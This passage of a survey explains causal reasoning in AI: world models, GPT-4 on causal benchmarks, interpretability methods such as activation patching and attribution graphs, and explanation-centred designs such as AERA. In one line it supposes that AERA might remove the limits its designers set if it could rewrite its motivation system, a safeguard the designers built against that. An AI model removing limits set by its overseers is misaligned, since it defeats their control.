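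$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an action that works half the time and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11 when $n$ is 51 and about 0.03 when $n$ is 501. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate world model if it meets the condition for long enough goals.

The extraction method asks the agent to pursue one of two incompatible goals, and the agent's first action shows which one it is pursuing. For example, someone could ask a robot to make a sticky door open either on more than 60 of the next 100 pushes or on 60 or fewer. Varying the number 60 until the robot's choice changes reveals roughly how often a push works.

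Richens and colleagues tested their method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the extracted world models still had low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. A second theorem shows that agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no world model, because the same policy can be optimal whatever the true probabilities are.

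The world model in this paper contains less causal information than the causal model in the earlier one. It describes the effects of the agent's own actions, but if two variables change during the same time step, it need not show which causes the other. An agent might therefore achieve any new goal in a familiar environment but fail when the environment changes.

The proof also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, whereas a chatbot may have only a user's three-sentence description of an illness. It is unknown whether current models succeed often enough on long goals to meet the theorem's condition. Accurate prediction alone does not show that a model has learned causal structure. For example, a network that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits predicted them well but did not apply Newton's laws to related tasks.

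### GPT-4 on causal questions

Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan provided the best-known early evidence about language models themselves in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023). According to *Deep Causal Learning* (2022), a survey with later additions, methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than earlier ones on several tasks:

- In the pairwise task, the model has to decide which of two named variables causes the other. The language models beat existing algorithms that work from data.
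- In the counterfactual task, accuracy reached 92%, which was 20 percentage points above the previous best.
- In the third task, the model reads a short story and identifies necessary causes, without which the outcome would not have happened, and sufficient causes, which would have been enough to bring it about. Accuracy was 86%.

In Pearl's firing squad story, each rifleman's shot is sufficient for the prisoner's death, but neither is necessary. A model that only identifies events that came before the death could not make this distinction.

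The pairwise comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the two kinds of method receive different information. The pairs come from the Tübingen collection, and one of them is altitude and temperature. Older algorithms have to infer the direction of causation from measurements. Language models are given the variables' names, so knowing that mountains are cold is enough to answer that pair. *Causal Inference with Large Language Model* (2024) describes this use of names and context as closer to human reasoning. That may be so, and using names is helpful in practice, but it does not test whether a model can discover a cause from data. Zečević and colleagues reject the high score as evidence of causal inference, and point out that the collection's compilers do not guarantee that all of its 108 answers are correct.

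To check whether the models had memorised the Tübingen collection, Kıcıman and colleagues had them fill in missing parts of its table. The survey *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023, with later additions) reports that GPT-3.5 reproduced 58% of the missing cells and 19% of entire rows, while GPT-4 reproduced 61% and 25%. It concludes that the collection was probably in the training data, but that memorisation only marginally affected the models' performance.

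These numbers cannot support that conclusion, because the check only tests whether the model has memorized the file. A model that cannot reproduce a row of the table may still have been trained on many statements that temperature falls with altitude, and the causal parrot hypothesis is about whether models have memorized facts like that one.

Later checks on other benchmarks gave mixed results. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) tested whether models could reconstruct widely used causal graphs, and the results cast doubt on using these graphs to test reasoning. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) tested whether gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, could write out five published networks from memory. The model reproduced Asia, a well-known network about lung disease, almost perfectly, but showed little or no memory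 of the other four.

In *DMCD* (2026), a language model helps infer causal graphs from descriptions of the variables. Tests found no evidence that memorised graphs explained the results, and the paper concludes that the model interpreted the descriptions. But a model can do that using general knowledge from its training text, so the results do not show that it could discover a cause nobody had written about.

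The counterfactual score has a different weakness. According to Zhao and colleagues, the questions came from the CRASS benchmark, where each item usually states one event and asks what would have happened without it. A question might ask whether a vase would have broken if it had not fallen. Advanced models now do very well on CRASS, but Zhao and colleagues doubt that this ability extends to long accounts with many interacting events or hidden factors. They report that models also do well at choosing causes in short passages, but much worse at judging how strongly each of several causes contributed to an event in a long text.

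Questions about interventions and counterfactuals may not require the kind of reasoning their wording suggests. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated such questions to train language models. Before filtering, 57.9% of them had answers that a model could calculate using only a lower level of Pearl's hierarchy.

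## The case that explanations can be recovered after training

A correct answer to a causal question does not show whether the network worked it out or repeated a sentence from its training data. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to tell these two cases apart by intervening on the internal parts of a trained network.

The case starts from researchers' access to the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can measure a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene at any point in the computation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrast this access with what is possible for weather, brains and economies, and conclude that researchers can put claims about a network's structure to the strictest experimental tests. Because researchers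 can rerun a network on the same input with one internal value changed, they can compute the answers to counterfactual questions about a single output. In a drug trial, they cannot rerun the trial on the same patients without the drug.

Access to a network's activity does not by itself explain the network, though. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine scientists who could record and alter all the activity in a brain, and note that many authors think such scientists would still be far from understanding thought. Interpretability researchers can already do this with neural networks, but they still need a description short enough to use.

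### Activation patching

An activation is a number that some part of a network outputs while processing an input. Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of activations for each token and update it layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads move information from one token's list to another's, and a feed-forward block processes each list separately. Both add their results to the lists.

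Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another input to see what it causes in the output. Millière and Buckner describe the method with two prompts about capitals:

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is", which it completes with "Paris", and save all the activations.
2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is", which it completes with "Berlin".
3. Run the Germany prompt again, but replace the activations of one part with those saved from the France run, and let the model finish.

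If "Paris" becomes much more likely in the third run, that part carries information about the country and the model uses this information to answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the effect with Pearl's notation for interventions:

$$\Delta F(o) = F(do(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o)$$

Here $o$ is the original activation, $\tilde{o}$ is its replacement, and $F$ is an output such as the probability of "Paris".

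An older method, probing, trains a separate program to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the network's activations. Success shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare probing to studying the ripples after block letters are thrown into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out what word the letters spelled, but that would not mean the pond represents the word.

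The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. Both prompts above ask for a capital, so a part of the model that detects only this has similar activations in both runs, and swapping those activations changes the output little. To find that part, a researcher would need a different pair of prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is".

Kevin Meng and colleagues used a variant of patching to find where a model recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, Meng's team first added random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. They then restored the original activations one location at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back. The two locations that stood out were feed-forward blocks in early layers, which retrieved the fact at the tokens for "Space Needle", and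 attention in later layers, which carried it to the last token, where the model produces its answer.

Each swap requires another run of the model, so testing every part of a large network takes a lot of computation. Researchers often estimate all the effects at once using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. They then test only the most promising parts by patching.

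### Causal abstraction

Patching shows which parts of a network matter for an output, but not what those parts compute. To test a claim about what they compute, researchers write down a simple algorithm and check whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm predicts.

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm, and $\tau$ a mapping that translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

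$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}(\tau(x))$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention $I \leftarrow i$ on the network that has a counterpart in the algorithm. In words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating first and then making the matching change in the algorithm.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate this with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. For example, triangle–triangle and triangle–square should give "no". The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

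- $B_1$ is 1 if the first pair matches, and 0 otherwise.
- $B_2$ is 1 if the second pair matches, and 0 otherwise.
- The answer is "yes" if $B_1 = B_2$.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network for the same task. Let 0 stand for a triangle and 1 for a square. The first layer has two units for each pair:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$$

$$h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3)$$

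The sum $d_1 = h_1 + h_2$ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it does not, and $d_2 = h_3 + h_4$ does the same for the second pair. The remaining layers compute

$$y = \max(0,\; |d_1 - d_2| - 0.99(d_1 + d_2))$$

and the network answers "yes" when $y$ is 0. The claim to test is that $h_1$ and $h_2$ together play the role of $B_1$, while $h_3$ and $h_4$ play the role of $B_2$.

One can test it by copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base.

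| Run | Input | $h_1, h_2$ | $h_3, h_4$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base with $h_1, h_2$ from source | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | yes |

The algorithm predicts the same result, because the source sets $B_1$ to 0 and $B_2$ is already 0 in the base, so the two are equal and the answer is "yes". Neither input gives "yes" by itself, so the swap cannot have worked by copying the source's answer.

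The definition requires the two to agree on every such swap, so a single match proves little. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use a larger hand-built network and three shapes, which gives 81 possible inputs and 6,561 combinations of base and source. Swapping both variables, each from a separate source, gives another 531,441. They provide code to check the condition.

These swaps can expose a wrong explanation that ordinary testing would miss. With only two shapes, a network could also get every answer right by comparing the first object with the third and the second with the fourth, then checking whether the two results agree. Suppose the base is 0, 0, 0, 0 and the source is 1, 1, 0, 0. The first pair matches in both inputs, so under the original algorithm, swapping $B_1$ leaves the answer at "yes". In the other network, the first comparison gives a mismatch on the source, so swapping in that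 result changes the answer to "no".

Networks trained on real data rarely match a simple algorithm perfectly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A high score supports an explanation but does not show that it is the only one that fits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether such explanations are unique.

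### Why researchers look for directions

In the hand-built network, each variable has its own neurons. Training usually spreads a variable over many neurons, and each neuron then carries parts of several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network that should answer "true" only when both inputs are 1. Its two neurons are, in rounded numbers,

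$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

and it answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. It is always correct. But suppose a researcher guesses that $h_1$ stores the first input and $h_2$ the second. Copying $h_1$ from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should then change the answer to "true". Instead, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false".

The network does store the two inputs separately, but each corresponds to a direction in activation space tilted 20 degrees from the neuron axes, rather than to a single neuron. If the researcher rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, swaps the first coordinate and undoes the rotation, the sum becomes 1.88 and the answer is "true".

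Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which finds such rotations automatically. It keeps the network and the algorithm fixed and adjusts the rotation until swaps in the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts. They tested it on a network that had learned hierarchical equality from examples. The best rotation from three runs reached an accuracy of 1.00, measured on the same data used to fit it. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60, where guessing would give about 0.50.

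A flexible enough search might find any algorithm in any network, so the researchers also ran theirs on untrained networks with random parameters. The search could not raise the accuracy in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. High accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that a network implements the algorithm when the network is very wide.

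Further interventions can correct an explanation that has already passed the test. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to decide whether one sentence implies another, as "a man is in a taxi" implies "a man is in a car". The search found directions that seemed to store whether the first sentence's key word ("taxi") implies the second's ("car"), again with an accuracy of 1.00. A second search split these directions almost perfectly into one part for each word, so BERT was storing the two words at that point in the network, not the relation between them. A similar test on the equality network failed to recover the identity of the first object, which is evidence that this network had learned the relation itself. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to the language model Alpaca by also learning how many dimensions each variable takes up.

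### Sparse autoencoders

Alignment search can only test an algorithm that someone has already thought of, but a sparse autoencoder searches for features without such a hypothesis. A feature here is a direction or unit in a network's activations that responds to one describable property of the input.

Networks can represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. A space with 1,000 dimensions has only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are *nearly* at right angles. If only a few features are active at a time, they interfere with one another only slightly. Superposition makes networks harder to interpret because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

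A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that researchers train on the activations of a frozen model. It turns a vector of activations $x$ into a much longer list $a$ of feature strengths, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$a = \sigma(xW_{enc} + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = aW_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

The function $\sigma$ typically sets negative values to zero, and the matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ are learned. Each row of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature. According to Zhang and colleagues, the list usually has 16 to 128 times as many entries as $x$. Training minimises

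$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second term is the sum of the feature strengths, weighted by $\lambda$, and it pushes most strengths to zero.

An example with two neurons and three features shows why the second term matters. Suppose the features point in directions 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \quad f_2 = (-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}), \quad f_3 = (-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$$

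The first neuron responds to all three features, so no single property describes what it responds to. If only $f_1$ is active, with strength 1, the activations are (1, 0). But strengths of $1+t$, $t$ and $t$ also rebuild (1, 0) exactly for any positive $t$, because the three directions sum to zero. The penalty is $\lambda(1 + 3t)$, which is smallest when $t$ is 0, so training favours the description in which only one feature is active.

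Researchers name a feature by looking at which inputs activate it. Zhang and colleagues report that Galichin and colleagues found features linked to reasoning by measuring activity around words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". This evidence is only correlational, since a later layer might cancel out a very active feature. To test whether a feature affects the output, researchers change its strength and run the rest of the model.

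### Attribution graphs

A list of features does not show how one leads to another. To show this, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* in March 2025. An attribution graph traces the steps a model takes from a single prompt to its output.

The method first builds a *replacement model* that is easier to read than the original. It uses a transcoder, which takes the input to a feed-forward block and predicts the block's output through sparse features, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds its own input. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers replace the feed-forward blocks with these features and keep the attention heads.

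The replacement is only an approximation, so the researchers adjust it for each prompt. They add error terms that make up the difference from the original model. They also hold fixed which tokens each attention head reads from and how the model rescales its activations. The input to each feature is then a weighted sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms, plus a constant. These contributions become the arrows of the graph.

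The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers prune it. They estimate how much each node influences the output, both directly and through other nodes, and remove the nodes and arrows that contribute little. Suppose one feature supplies 60% of the input to a second, which supplies 50% of the input to the output. The path through both has a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A node's total influence is the sum of the weights of all its paths to the output.

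The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers weaken or strengthen the graph's features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the arrows predict.

In Anthropic's best-known example, its model Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and correctly answered "Austin". A model could do this by linking Dallas directly to Austin, without working out which state Dallas is in. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin, so both routes contributed.

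The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is strong evidence that the answer depended on an intermediate step about the state, and that later steps can work with a different state. The model wrote no reasoning before its answer, so its text could not have revealed this intermediate step. Even when a model describes its method, the description may be wrong, as in a later example about adding two-digit numbers. Anthropic has since released open-source tools that let outside researchers build and test such graphs.

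### Explanation by mechanism

Millière and Buckner argue that these methods provide explanation in the ordinary scientific sense. Philosophers of science such as Peter Machamer and Carl Craver hold that a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, what the parts do, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. Biologists give this kind of explanation of how a nerve cell passes on a signal. The Dallas graph has the same form. Its parts are features, which strengthen or weaken one another and are organised so that the state comes before the capital.

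Patching also provides a kind of evidence familiar from other sciences. Researchers intervene on part of a network to learn what it contributes, just as pharmacologists block a receptor and geneticists remove a gene. The results answer the what-if questions that Woodward requires an explanation to answer.

Causal abstraction also helps answer the objection that, on Woodward's account, the best explanation of a network would be the full list of its parameters. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, citing crimson rather than red as the cause adds detail but wrongly suggests that the exact shade mattered, since the bird would also have pecked at scarlet. Similarly, the equality algorithm leaves out the exact activations to show which differences change the answer.

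Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask that an explanation match a model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it matches the outputs, and *explanatorily* faithful if it matches both. For example, an explanation of one of the two equality networks would predict every answer the other gives, but it would describe the wrong comparisons.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that the whole project depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that allow networks to generalise. Being able to measure everything in a network does not guarantee this, because the network might still have no short, accurate description.

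Researchers can test a recovered description by using it on new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a model that must decide whether a price lies between two numbers, first in one currency and then in another. They report that Huang and colleagues found the internal variables behind tasks like this and used them to predict how models would behave on altered versions. The models tended to answer correctly when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already used.

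## The case for systems built around explanation

Interpretability tools can recover an explanation only if the trained network contains something a person can understand. Some researchers would rather not depend on that, so they want developers to design systems with explanations, or at least separable parts, from the start.

Explanation and modularity are separate requirements. A car engine has separable parts but does not explain anything, and a machine might explain its observations to itself in a form that no person could read. Someone can therefore accept the argument for either one and reject the argument for the other.

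### Explanation as part of learning

Thórisson (2021), in *The ‘Explanation Hypothesis’ in General Self-Supervised Learning*, argues that a general learner needs explanations for its own use, even if it never explains itself to anyone. He uses "self-supervised" to mean learning without a teacher. Developers of language models usually use the word much more narrowly, for training a network to predict parts of its data.

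The hypothesis rests on three claims:

- A good explanation of something refers to relations among its parts and with its surroundings, especially causal relations.
- Learning about something new means starting from almost nothing and improving on the first guesses, which takes reasoning.
- The learner must be able to inspect its own knowledge and how it acquired that knowledge, so that it can compare and change individual pieces.

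Suppose a household robot finds a puddle on the kitchen floor. The robot must work out which of the thousands of things it knows matter here, because no designer could have listed them in advance. It might guess that a pipe is leaking or that someone spilled a drink. Reasoning from an observation to its possible causes is called abduction. The guesses conflict, so the robot must weigh the reasons for each. A puddle that comes back after mopping, for example, favours the pipe. Thórisson calls a coherent set of such reasons an explanation. On his account, the learner needs explanation both to form hypotheses and to choose between them.

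Thórisson argues that any general learner must reason. Information about the world arrives piece by piece, so the learner must be able to find one piece of its knowledge, compare it with alternatives and revise it. He considers any process that does this functionally equivalent to reasoning, however engineers implement it. He answers the objection that animals learn without anything like human argument by saying that a rabbit also relies on abductive explanation, but in a limited form that it cannot report. In 2021 he wrote that no neural networks learned cumulatively, because their learning stops after training, and that they had no way to address separate pieces of their knowledge.

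These replies defend the hypothesis by weakening it. If a rabbit's brain can explain things to itself without explicit symbols, then perhaps a neural network can too, and developers would not need a different design. To rule networks out, Thórisson needs the stronger claim that causal relations must be explicit and individually addressable. His argument from novelty shows that a learner must be able to revise parts of its knowledge, but not that its designers must supply the format of that knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent that worked out a new causal graph in every episode. It had an expert to copy and only a handful of variables, so it was not a general learner in Thórisson's sense, but it shows that a network can identify new causal links without a built-in causal notation.

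In *The Future of AI Research*, Thórisson and Minsky (2022) say that a general intelligence must combine causal relations, reasoning and cognitive development. They acknowledge that these may not be sufficient.

### How AERA represents causes

Thórisson and his collaborators have also built a system along these lines, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture (AERA), described in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel et al., 2013). AERA starts with a small amount of code from its designers, called a seed, then adds small models based on its experience and discards those that keep predicting badly.

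An AERA model consists of a left-hand pattern, a right-hand pattern and equations called guards. The left-hand pattern describes a cause and the right-hand pattern its effect. The guards calculate the values in one pattern from the values in the other, and the 2013 version allows only linear ones. In a simplified example, a robot's hand is at position $p$ and receives a command to move by $d$, which puts it at

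$$p' = p + d$$

AERA can use this one model in several ways:

- **Prediction:** If the hand is at 10 cm and the command is to move 5 cm, the model predicts that it will be at 15 cm.
- **Planning:** If the goal is to have the hand at 25 cm, the model works backwards and produces the sub-goal of issuing a command to move 15 cm.
- **Assumption:** If the hand was at 10 cm and is now at 18 cm, the model suggests that something moved it by 8 cm.

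*The Construction of Reality in an AI*, a 2023 review, classes AERA's backward chaining from goals to causes as abductive reasoning.

AERA stores each observation as a fact with a likelihood between 0 and 1 and a period during which it is supposed to hold. Whenever a model makes a prediction, AERA records the model, its input and its output, and treats that record as a new observation. It can therefore model its own operation with the same machinery it uses to model the outside world. The designers prevent AERA from rewriting the part that manages its motivations, since it might otherwise remove the limits they set.

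A model like the one for the robot's hand has explicit semantics because anyone can read it, but it may not describe a real cause. Thórisson (2020), in *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning*, proposes that this kind of learning starts from observed correlations. Suppose AERA detects that rain follows a low barometer reading and stores a model with the reading on the left and the rain on the right. The model predicts rain well. But if the goal is to water a garden, working backwards produces the sub-goal of a low reading, and AERA might try to turn the needle. The attempt would fail, and AERA would treat the failure as evidence against the model. So AERA still has to act on the world to separate causes from correlations, as the causal hierarchy theorem suggests. Explicit models do, however, allow a person to find the mistake and delete it.

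*Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation* (Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson, 2024) describes how such a system could also give reasons for its plans. In its example, an agent walking to fetch water sees a dark shape ahead on the path. The shape may be a snake, which would block the path, so this possibility counts as an attack on the plan. The agent throws a stone at the shape to see whether it moves. If it doesn't, the agent can conclude that the shape is not a snake and carry on. The plan, the attacks on it and the defences form a graph, which the agent can use to explain why it threw the stone if someone asks.

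Since the same graph selects the action, this answer would be a faithful explanation as long as the agent reports the graph correctly, though it could still be wrong about snakes. Eberding and colleagues also say their explanations are about the environment and do not depend on who receives them, so a graph with ten thousand arguments would meet their definition even if nobody could follow it. At the time, AERA could not handle conflicting goals or competing ways to reach a goal, and they were adding argument graphs so that it could.

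### Errors that a system cannot reach

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, also puts explanation at the centre but starts from the philosophy of science. Karl Popper held that knowledge grows when people propose conjectures that go beyond their data and then try to refute them. The physicist David Deutsch added that a good explanation is hard to vary. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons well because a different tilt would produce different seasons, whereas a storyteller can adjust a myth about a grieving goddess to fit any weather.

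Thomas defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system creates explanatory knowledge, and competence as the ability to use such knowledge. By these definitions, a language model can be highly competent but have little intelligence. He proposes them as conventions, so they cannot settle any dispute about what models do.

Thomas's more substantial claim is that language models have a closed hypothesis space. Once developers have chosen an architecture, a vocabulary and a maximum input length, training can only adjust the parameters, so it selects from a fixed set of ways to predict the next token. The system may make errors that no hypothesis available to it would correct. For example, a system that can represent only correlations will never find out which of them are spurious. Thomas thinks a general intelligence must notice when its hypotheses are inadequate and invent new kinds,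 without waiting for an engineer to change its design.

A closed family of hypotheses can still be enormous. A language model can write out a theory with variables that no one has named before, unlike the pocket calculator Thomas compares it to, which has a few fixed functions. A physicist can also come up with a new law without a new brain architecture. The fact that the family is fixed therefore doesn't show that an error is unreachable for a language model. Thomas would have to show that the family lacks the right hypothesis or that training cannot find it.

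Thomas argues that when a model produces what looks like a new idea in a conversation, it is using borrowed intelligence, because the person chose the questions, criticised the replies, brought in outside facts and kept the good parts. He also points out that the model's parameters did not change during the conversation. His explanation is plausible for many conversations, and researchers can test it by running the model without the person.

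Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) tested an intermediate approach in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*. Their language-model agents had to work out which objects switch on a machine, and in one version the rule changed partway through. When separate monitors detected signs that an agent's assumptions no longer fitted, they gave it new lines of enquiry, all four of which the researchers had written beforehand. The agents' explicit set of hypotheses grew during the task, but only in directions that people had already thought of, so this is not yet conjecture in Thomas's sense.

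### Keeping objects apart

The arguments for modularity do not require a machine to explain anything. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) ask only that a network represent things in parts it can recombine. They think networks generalise worse than people because networks cannot flexibly bind together information that belongs to the same thing.

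A network with four units, for red, green, apple and pear, can represent a red apple by activating the units for red and apple. But it cannot distinguish a red apple next to a green pear from a green apple next to a red pear, because both scenes activate all four units and nothing in the activations links a colour to a fruit. Researchers call this the superposition catastrophe. It is a different problem from the superposition that sparse autoencoders address.

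A network can avoid mixing up the features of different objects by keeping a separate set of activations for each object. Greff and colleagues divide the task into segregation (splitting raw input into objects), representation (keeping the objects apart inside the network) and composition (using them in new combinations). They would rather do this within neural networks than attach a network to a conventional symbolic program. A purely neural approach takes less hand engineering for each task and lets every layer keep adjusting to the others. They also point out that brains behave like symbol manipulators without explicit symbolic structure.

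Greff and colleagues argued that neural networks struggle to bind properties to objects because their architecture and weights, which stay the same after training, largely fix where information goes. This is less true of transformers than of older designs, because the tokens an attention head reads from depend on the current input. When a transformer processes "a red apple and a green pear", it can add "red" to the activations for "apple" and "green" to those for "pear". Greff and colleagues acknowledged that attention had given encouraging results in certain domains, but said that the general problem remained. It is now hard to maintain that networks cannot bind at all in text, so the disagreement is about how reliably they do it. Images are harder, since a model that cuts a picture into square patches may put half an apple and half a pear in the same patch.

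### Mechanisms that change one at a time

Bernhard Schölkopf and his collaborators base their case for modules on how the world is organised. Their principle of independent causal mechanisms, as Thomas restates it, is that the mechanism producing an effect is independent of the process that produces its causes. This goes further than the modularity of a structural causal model, in which changing one equation leaves the others unchanged. Under the principle, the mechanisms are also not tuned to one another, so knowing one gives no information about the rest. In *Toward Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues add that a change in conditions usually affects only a few mechanisms.

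An example with altitude and temperature shows why this would help a learner. Suppose that 20% of the towns in one country and 60% in another are at high altitude, and that altitude affects temperature the same way in both.

| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| $P(\text{high})$ | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| $P(\text{cold} \mid \text{high})$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| $P(\text{cold} \mid \text{low})$ | 0.30 | 0.30 |
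| $P(\text{cold})$ | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| $P(\text{high} \mid \text{cold})$ | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| $P(\text{high} \mid \text{warm})$ | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The top three numbers describe the first country completely, and so do the bottom three. A learner that stores the top three, which run from cause to effect, has to relearn only one of them when it moves to the second country, while a learner that stores the bottom three has to relearn them all. Both make the same predictions in the first country, so training there doesn't favor the version that transfers more easily.

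Separate parts would also reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while it learns a new one. Thomas uses a standard approximation. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients for tasks A and B, a training step of size $\eta$ on task B changes the loss on task A by about

$$\Delta R_A \approx -\eta \langle g_A, g_B \rangle$$

If task A and another task use different parameters, the dot product of their gradients is zero, and training on the other task doesn't affect A. If they share two parameters, with gradients of (2, 1) and (−3, 1), the dot product is −5, and a gradient step of size 0.01 on the other task raises A's loss by about 0.05.

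Real mechanisms are not always independent, though. Thomas lists feedback control, conservation laws and species that evolve together as systematic exceptions. In a house with a thermostat, the heating responds to how fast the house loses heat, so the two look tuned to each other. He replies that models of such cases often leave out a mechanism. Once the thermostat is in the model, the heater and the walls are independent again. He accepts that some couplings, such as quantum entanglement, will remain. His reply works for the thermostat, but a researcher could explain away any failure of the principle by inventing another hidden mechanism. An added mechanism ought therefore to predict something new.

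Neural networks pose a more practical difficulty. In the table, altitude and temperature are given variables, but a network may receive only satellite images. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge this and treat finding the right high-level variables as a central open problem.

### Symbols and scale

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants developers to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, an approach that Greff and colleagues prefer to avoid. His disagreement with the advocates of scale became very public in May 2022, just after DeepMind released Gato. Nando de Freitas, a lead researcher at DeepMind, wrote on Twitter, "It’s all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He added that symbols are tools, and that big networks have no trouble creating and manipulating them.

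In a response quoted by The Next Web, Marcus called de Freitas's position "Scaling-Uber-Alles", though he admitted that this was not entirely fair, because de Freitas wanted better data and memory as well as larger models. Marcus thought Gato could do things no earlier system could, but was just as unreliable as its predecessors. He wrote that building general intelligence would require researchers to learn from how people reason and represent concepts.

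Marcus's argument for symbols is much older than Gato. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he discussed networks that learn to copy binary numbers from examples that all end in 0, such as 1010 and 0100. After seeing these examples, a person given 1111 will usually answer 1111, but a simple network tends to answer 1110. Each of its output units learns separately, and the last one has only been trained to produce 0. A program with the rule "output $x$" avoids this mistake because $x$ is a variable that can stand for any number. Marcus therefore wants hybrids in which networks handle perception and learning from data, while symbolic parts handle variables, rules and explicit knowledge.

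Both pieces of evidence are now dated. Developers have since trained far larger and more capable models than Gato. Attention also lets a transformer copy any token from its input, which is fairly close to having a variable. In 2025 Marcus replied that newer models such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had proved him right, because they did better when they could run code, and a network that runs code is a hybrid. He has a point, since a Python program is as symbolic as anything he has asked for. But the network generates the program, and it learned how in training. This is good evidence that symbols are useful tools for a network, as de Freitas had also said, but weaker evidence that designers must build symbols into the reasoning itself.

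### Readable models for serious decisions

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read instead of relying on post-hoc explanations of models they cannot. Her concern is accountability, and her argument would hold even if black boxes reasoned well about causes.

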